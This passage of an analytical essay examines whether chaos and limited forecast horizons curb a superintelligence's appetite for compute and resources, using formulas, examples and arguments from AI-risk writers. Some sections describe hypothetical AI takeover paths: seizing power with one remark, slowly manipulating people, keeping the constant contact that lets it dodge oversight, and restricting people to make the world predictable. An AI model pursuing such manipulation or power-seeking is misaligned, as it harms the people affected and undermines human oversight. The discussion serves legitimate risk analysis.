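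Heninger and Johnson are more cautious. They accept that AI could far outperform people at many tasks, but they claim that even a mind with unlimited compute could not do some tasks well, and that forecasting a chaotic system is one of these.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a related argument in 2022, which AI Impacts summarises. They claimed intelligence matters more for short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, than for long-term ones, where people do best with rules of thumb. An AI that ran a company might therefore have no advantage over a human chief executive with AI advisers. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, also includes intrinsic complexity among the limits on what intelligence can achieve. He expects even a very powerful AI to predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than today's people and computers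 can.

The AI researcher François Chollet reaches a similar conclusion without relying on chaos. According to the economics newsletter Noahpinion, he conjectures that intelligence has an upper bound, and that improving it is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller. Most of these writers discuss what an AI could do. The sixth step extends their argument to what an AI would want, and this extension needs its own support.

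### Plans that don't need long forecasts

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that better plans need longer forecasts. Guinn ends by suggesting that accurate forecasts of human-scale events may be impossible beyond minutes, hours or days. Yet a railway timetable is a fairly accurate forecast of where thousands of trains will be on a given morning three months from now. Staff hold trains, change crews and correct delays as they arise, so nobody has to foresee the delays.

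Commenters on Heninger and Johnson's essay made the same point. One wrote that we respond to chaotic weather partly by forecasting it and partly by finding ways to handle whatever comes. Another suggested that an AI asked to solve a problem would offer plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* responds to the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argued in 2016 that uncertainty eventually overwhelms any forecast and so limits how intelligent anything can be. The paper grants that no AI could make one master plan covering every possibility. But experts at most games can't work out a winning strategy from the first move, and they still beat novices by reacting better as the game develops. An AI that learned and responded faster than its opponents would have the same advantage. It could also exploit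 events that nobody foresaw by predicting what would follow. The attacks of 11 September 2001 took most people by surprise, but once they had happened, forecasters could have estimated whether the United States would threaten war and whether Osama bin Laden would flee.

This reply works for plans that an agent can revise, but much less well for decisions that are expensive to reverse, such as where to build a dam.

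The claim that the important systems are chaotic is only partly true. Some are chaotic but slow. AI Impacts puts the Lyapunov time of the Earth's mantle at at least about 100,000 years, so chaos there does not limit forecasts over a human lifetime. In other systems, such as mass persuasion, the details are chaotic but a plan depends only on averages. Averages can drift unpredictably, though, and Heninger and Johnson add that a system may settle into any of several patterns depending on how it starts. Nobody has shown how often either of these happens in human affairs, so how much the claim supports the argument is a matter of judgement.

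Barak and Edelman's evidence that intelligence brings weak returns on long-term goals is indirect. In Swedish data, doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive scores than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts offers an explanation that doesn't assume a ceiling on skill. If an extra point of intelligence helps a chief executive less than an extra point of charm, companies will choose the charming candidate. The data also show who gets these jobs, but testing the theory would require measuring how much intelligence helps people once they have them.

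### People have managed so far

The essay *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument's six steps would also show that people could never have built cities. If chaos makes planning nearly useless, it should have made human planning nearly useless too. Since people did build cities, the world must be regular enough for intelligence to be useful.

This refutes the claim that chaos makes intelligence worthless. A defender could make the weaker claim that people have already found most of the useful regularities, leaving little for a superintelligence to find. According to the essay, nobody has shown this, there is no principled reason to assume it, and anyone who tried to show it would also have to explain why human progress won't stop.

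How much forecasts can still improve varies by field. Detailed simulations suggest that mid-latitude weather forecasts may be extended by only about another week. Political forecasts have more room to improve, since ordinary forecasters do much worse than superforecasters. Some evidence also suggests that extra ability still helps at the top of the human range. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites a long-running study of people who had scored in the top 1% as children. Of the highest quarter of that group, 3% later had a permanent post at one of the 50 leading American universities, compared with 0.4% of the lowest quarter. This is a correlation, and academic careers do not test long-range planning, but the result gives no sign that the benefits of ability stop just above the level of the average expert.

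### How fast the returns fall

The fourth step, that compute extends forecasts slowly, has the best support. The size of the effect follows from the formulas for the horizon. When a forecaster spends compute on a finer grid in a simple chaotic system, the horizon $T$ grows with the logarithm of compute $C$. In turbulence, it falls short of a fixed limit by an amount proportional to $C^{-1/6}$. With $k$ and $A$ as constants, the gain from one more unit of compute is

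$$\frac{dT}{dC} = \frac{k}{C} \quad\text{(simple chaos)}, \qquad \frac{dT}{dC} = \frac{A}{6}\,C^{-7/6} \quad\text{(turbulence)}.$$

The same calculation works for the other cases. If the starting point is known exactly, the horizon grows as compute raised to a power between 1/5 and 1/4. If fixed measurement errors dominate, a second-order grid leaves a shortfall proportional to $C^{-1/2}$.

| Situation | Gain from one more unit of compute | After a tenfold increase in compute |
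| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact starting point | proportional to $C^{-0.8}$ to $C^{-0.75}$ | about a sixth as large |
| Finer grid, simple chaos | proportional to $C^{-1}$ | a tenth as large |
| Finer grid, turbulence | proportional to $C^{-7/6}$ | about a fifteenth as large |
| Fixed measurement errors | proportional to $C^{-3/2}$ | about a thirtieth as large |

So imperfect instruments can make extra compute lose its value even faster than turbulence does.

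None of these gains ever reaches zero, and a small positive gain doesn't tell an agent whether to buy. Someone with idle processors and free electricity should use them for any improvement at all, while someone who pays for each processor should stop much sooner. If an extra unit of foresight is worth $v$ and a unit of compute costs $c$, the agent should stop when

$$v\,\frac{dT}{dC} = c.$$

In simple chaos this gives $cC = vk$. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.6 days to a weather forecast, roughly the historical rate, so that $k$ is 0.26 days. If an extra day of range is worth $100 million a year, the agent should spend $26 million a year on compute. This budget doesn't depend on the price of compute, so the agent buys twice as much when the price halves. It also buys ten times as much if an extra day is worth ten times more.

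In turbulence, the agent stops buying computing power when its computing cost equals one sixth of the value of the foresight it still lacks. For example, a forecast of a 1 km eddy from a 100 m grid falls 214 seconds short of the limit. Suppose this forecast costs one cent to compute and measurements can match the resolution of any grid.

| Value of one extra second | Compute bought, relative to the 100 m grid | Bill | Remaining shortfall |
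| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | 1,100 | $11 | 67 s |
| $1,000 | 410,000 | $4,100 | 25 s |
| $1 million | 150 million | $1.5 million | 9 s |

An agent with a million times as much at stake buys about 140,000 times as much compute and gains 57 seconds of foresight. The limit on the horizon does restrain the agent, since its spending on compute falls from the value of 11 seconds of foresight to the value of 1.5 seconds. But the amount of compute it buys still grows almost as fast as the stakes, so an agent with very large ambitions can still want a very large amount of compute despite sharply diminishing returns.

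The example assumes that every extra second of foresight is worth the same. If distant foresight is worth less, the agent stops gathering compute earlier. For instance, if each further day of a weather forecast is worth half as much as the day before, a tenfold increase in compute cuts the value of one more unit of compute to about a fifteenth of what it was, instead of a tenth.

### Compute with other uses

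For a superintelligence, the main drawback of forecasting is that it takes processors away from other work, such as designing machines, searching for proofs or running more copies of the AI. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay imagined an AI equivalent to ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, working together at a hundred times human speed. It would be far more capable than humanity without being omniscient.

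Suppose one of these other uses returns a steady $w$ per unit of compute, while forecasting returns $vk/C$. The agent should put compute into forecasting until the two returns are equal, at $C = vk/w$, and put the rest into the other use. A shorter forecast horizon then changes how the agent divides its compute but not how much it wants in total. This conclusion depends on the assumption of a steady return, which is doubtful.

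Other uses of compute also have diminishing returns. Guinn measured them in chess by having the program Stockfish analyse 100 positions from the middle of games. Searches of $2^{23}$ (about 8 million) positions picked one of the three best moves as often as searches 128 times as large. Beyond about half a million positions, each doubling changed the chosen move only 5% of the time. However, a four-hour search by Stockfish itself determined which moves counted as best, so the test could not detect good moves that Stockfish undervalues. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* also mentions that AlphaZero, a neural network, decisively beat Stockfish in a thousand-game match, so a better method raised the returns to compute after they had levelled off for Stockfish.

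Copies of a superintelligence can also run out of useful work. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator that illustrates Amodei's essay, lists his other limits on intelligence: experiments take time, data may be missing, people may resist, and physical laws restrict what is possible. A million copies waiting for one laboratory result would achieve little more than a thousand copies would. These limits are reasons to expect demand for compute to level off, but they are unrelated to chaos.

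Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* addresses a similar argument, that AI will stay weak because hard mathematical problems take vastly more computing as they get slightly larger. Gwern replies that agents rarely need exact answers to the hardest cases. For example, the travelling-salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, and the computing needed to guarantee an answer can grow explosively with the number of cities. Yet researchers have found a route through 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05% of the best possible. Better approximations can't extend a forecast horizon, because they can't recover information that chaos has destroyed, but Gwern's reply does show why more computing power can keep improving design and search after it stops improving forecasts.

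### When a small edge wins

Guinn concedes that modest improvements can still matter. A machine that predicts the stock market five seconds ahead of its rivals can dominate trading. A player who finds a better chess move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, wins 60% to 70% of games. This concession weakens the fifth step, because slightly better foresight can produce much better results.

Gwern adds that advantages build up over repeated contests. By the standard rating formula, the best chess program of 2016 would win about 94% of games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, but 99.8% of five-game matches. Repetition helps only an agent that gets several attempts and survives its losses. An AI that would be shut down after one failed attempt to seize power would have no later attempts to make up for bad luck.

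Competition also changes how much compute is worth buying. In simple chaos, two rivals with compute $C_1$ and $C_2$ have horizons that differ by

$$T_1 - T_2 = k\ln\frac{C_1}{C_2}.$$

Only the ratio matters. A rival who doubles a small computer gains as much of a lead as one who doubles a huge one, and the other has to double as well to catch up. Suppose that the odds of winning some prize $V$ equal this ratio of compute. When the rivals are level, one more unit raises a rival's chance of winning by $1/(4C)$, so each should keep buying until

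$$\frac{V}{4C} = c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad cC = \frac{V}{4}.$$

Each of the two rivals spends a quarter of the prize and still has an even chance of winning it. If the prize is $100 billion, they spend $50 billion between them. So logarithmic returns do not prevent an arms race in compute.

A fixed limit on forecasting makes such a race less intense. If both rivals can already forecast the 1 km eddy to within 10 seconds of the limit, neither can ever lead by more than 10 seconds. Whether a race for foresight eventually dies down therefore depends on whether the kind of chaos involved sets a fixed limit, and nobody knows whether it does in markets or wars.

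### Which plans chaos does rule out

Chaos makes some plans unworkable for any intelligence. These plans depend on the exact state of a chaotic system after its forecast horizon, give the agent no chance to observe and correct along the way, and have no other route to the same end. One example is the plan in the AI Impacts story, in which an AI wins power through a single remark. In another, an agent nudges the air today and tries to steer a particular storm next month without intervening again.

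Some comments on Heninger and Johnson's essay strengthen the case against such plans. One commenter said that very small pushes can steer chaotic systems, but another replied that this takes ongoing intervention and that a rival can cancel the pushes or act at random. If influence over a human mind also needs constant renewal, a person whom an AI is slowly manipulating might recover by spending time out of its reach.

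This may make an AI easier to oversee, because a plan that needs constant correction also needs constant contact, and people can notice or cut off repeated contact more easily than a single remark. But that is little reassurance when an AI has legitimate reasons to be in constant contact, as a popular assistant does. Other commenters noted that ordinary people already manipulate one another quite well without long forecasts.

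### Buying sensors and simpler surroundings instead

An agent that gains little from more forecasting compute could put its resources elsewhere. Under Omohundro's resource balance principle, an agent should divide its resources among its parts, including its computing and its sense organs, so that a little extra would help each part equally. The principle doesn't require computing to come first, and Self-Aware Systems' chess robot buys books as well as processors.

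The principle gives a simple rule for forecasts of simple chaos. Let $M$ be spending on measurement and $K$ spending on computing, and suppose that each kind of error falls as one over the square root of what the agent spends on it:

$$\text{error} = \frac{a}{\sqrt{M}} + \frac{b}{\sqrt{K}}.$$

The error is smallest for a given budget when measurement's share of the spending equals its share of the error. Suppose an agent spends half its budget on measurement, which causes 90% of the error. The best split gives measurement 81% of the budget, at which point it also causes 81% of the remaining error. This change cuts the total error by 13% and, if errors double daily, extends the forecast by about five hours.

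After that one adjustment, the best split stays the same as the budget grows, so an agent that doubles its budget should double both its instruments and its computers. In this model, better measurement replaces some compute at first, but later budget growth raises the demand for both.

Sensor data also need processing, and assimilation already takes up much of ECMWF's computing. The network that could recover every eddy in a cubic kilometre of air would make about $8 \times 10^{16}$ reports a second. If each report took a thousand operations to process, an illustrative figure, the network would need 80 computers, each performing $10^{18}$ operations a second. It would also need material for its sensors and, on the earlier assumptions, gigawatts of power.

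An agent can instead make its surroundings easier to predict. AI Impacts suggests that any intelligent planner has some bias towards reducing chaos, because designs and plans are easier to make in a predictable world. It compares this to the political scientist James C. Scott's observation that planned forests, farms and cities tend to be less complex than unplanned ones. Gwern's example is a warehouse with lines or barcodes on the floor, so robots don't need to navigate well. The bias has limits, since engineers sometimes want chaos, for instance to mix fluids or roll dice.

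Amodei credits much of the progress in biology to tools for measurement and programmable intervention. According to a LessWrong discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, he thinks such tools are powerful because they "cut through intrinsic complexity and data limitations". Researchers can use them to observe or change a cell without first predicting everything it will do, although designing the tools may itself take a great deal of computing.

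Simplifying the surroundings also takes resources. A farmer who doesn't trust the seasonal forecast can build a greenhouse, which needs glass, steel and heating but very little computing. An agent that did this on a large scale would want less computing power for forecasting and more land, material and energy. So even if the sixth step of the argument were correct, it would not imply that the agent is harmless. An agent that values predictability might also restrict what people can do, because people are hard to predict. This is speculation, but the reasoning is the same as for the barcodes on the warehouse floor.

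Competition with rivals could instead increase a superintelligence's demand for computing power. In a talk abstract published by Self-Aware Systems (2009), Omohundro proposed that competing agents would make themselves so complex that others had to waste resources sensing and modelling them. He called this "Mutually Assured Distraction" and hoped it would give all sides a reason to make peace. If some problems are much harder to solve than to pose, weaker agents might survive alongside stronger ones. Until they made peace, though, each agent would want more compute and more sensors because the others were hard to predict.

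For these reasons, chaos probably weakens the case for spending compute on very long forecasts much more than the case for compute in general, and it weakens the case for gathering resources least. The effect on long forecasts follows from the formulas, but the comparisons with compute in general and with resources depend on a judgement about how useful design, search, copies and control would be to an agent that nobody has built.

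No superintelligence exists, but researchers could test the idea on present AI systems. They could place an AI in a simulated chaotic world, give it a goal and a budget, and let it choose among processors, sensors and devices that act on the world. They would then vary the world's Lyapunov exponent and record what the AI bought. If faster chaos only moved spending from processors to sensors and devices, that would support redirection. If total spending fell even though the AI had no other use for the money, that would suggest a limited horizon restrains it more than the theory predicts.
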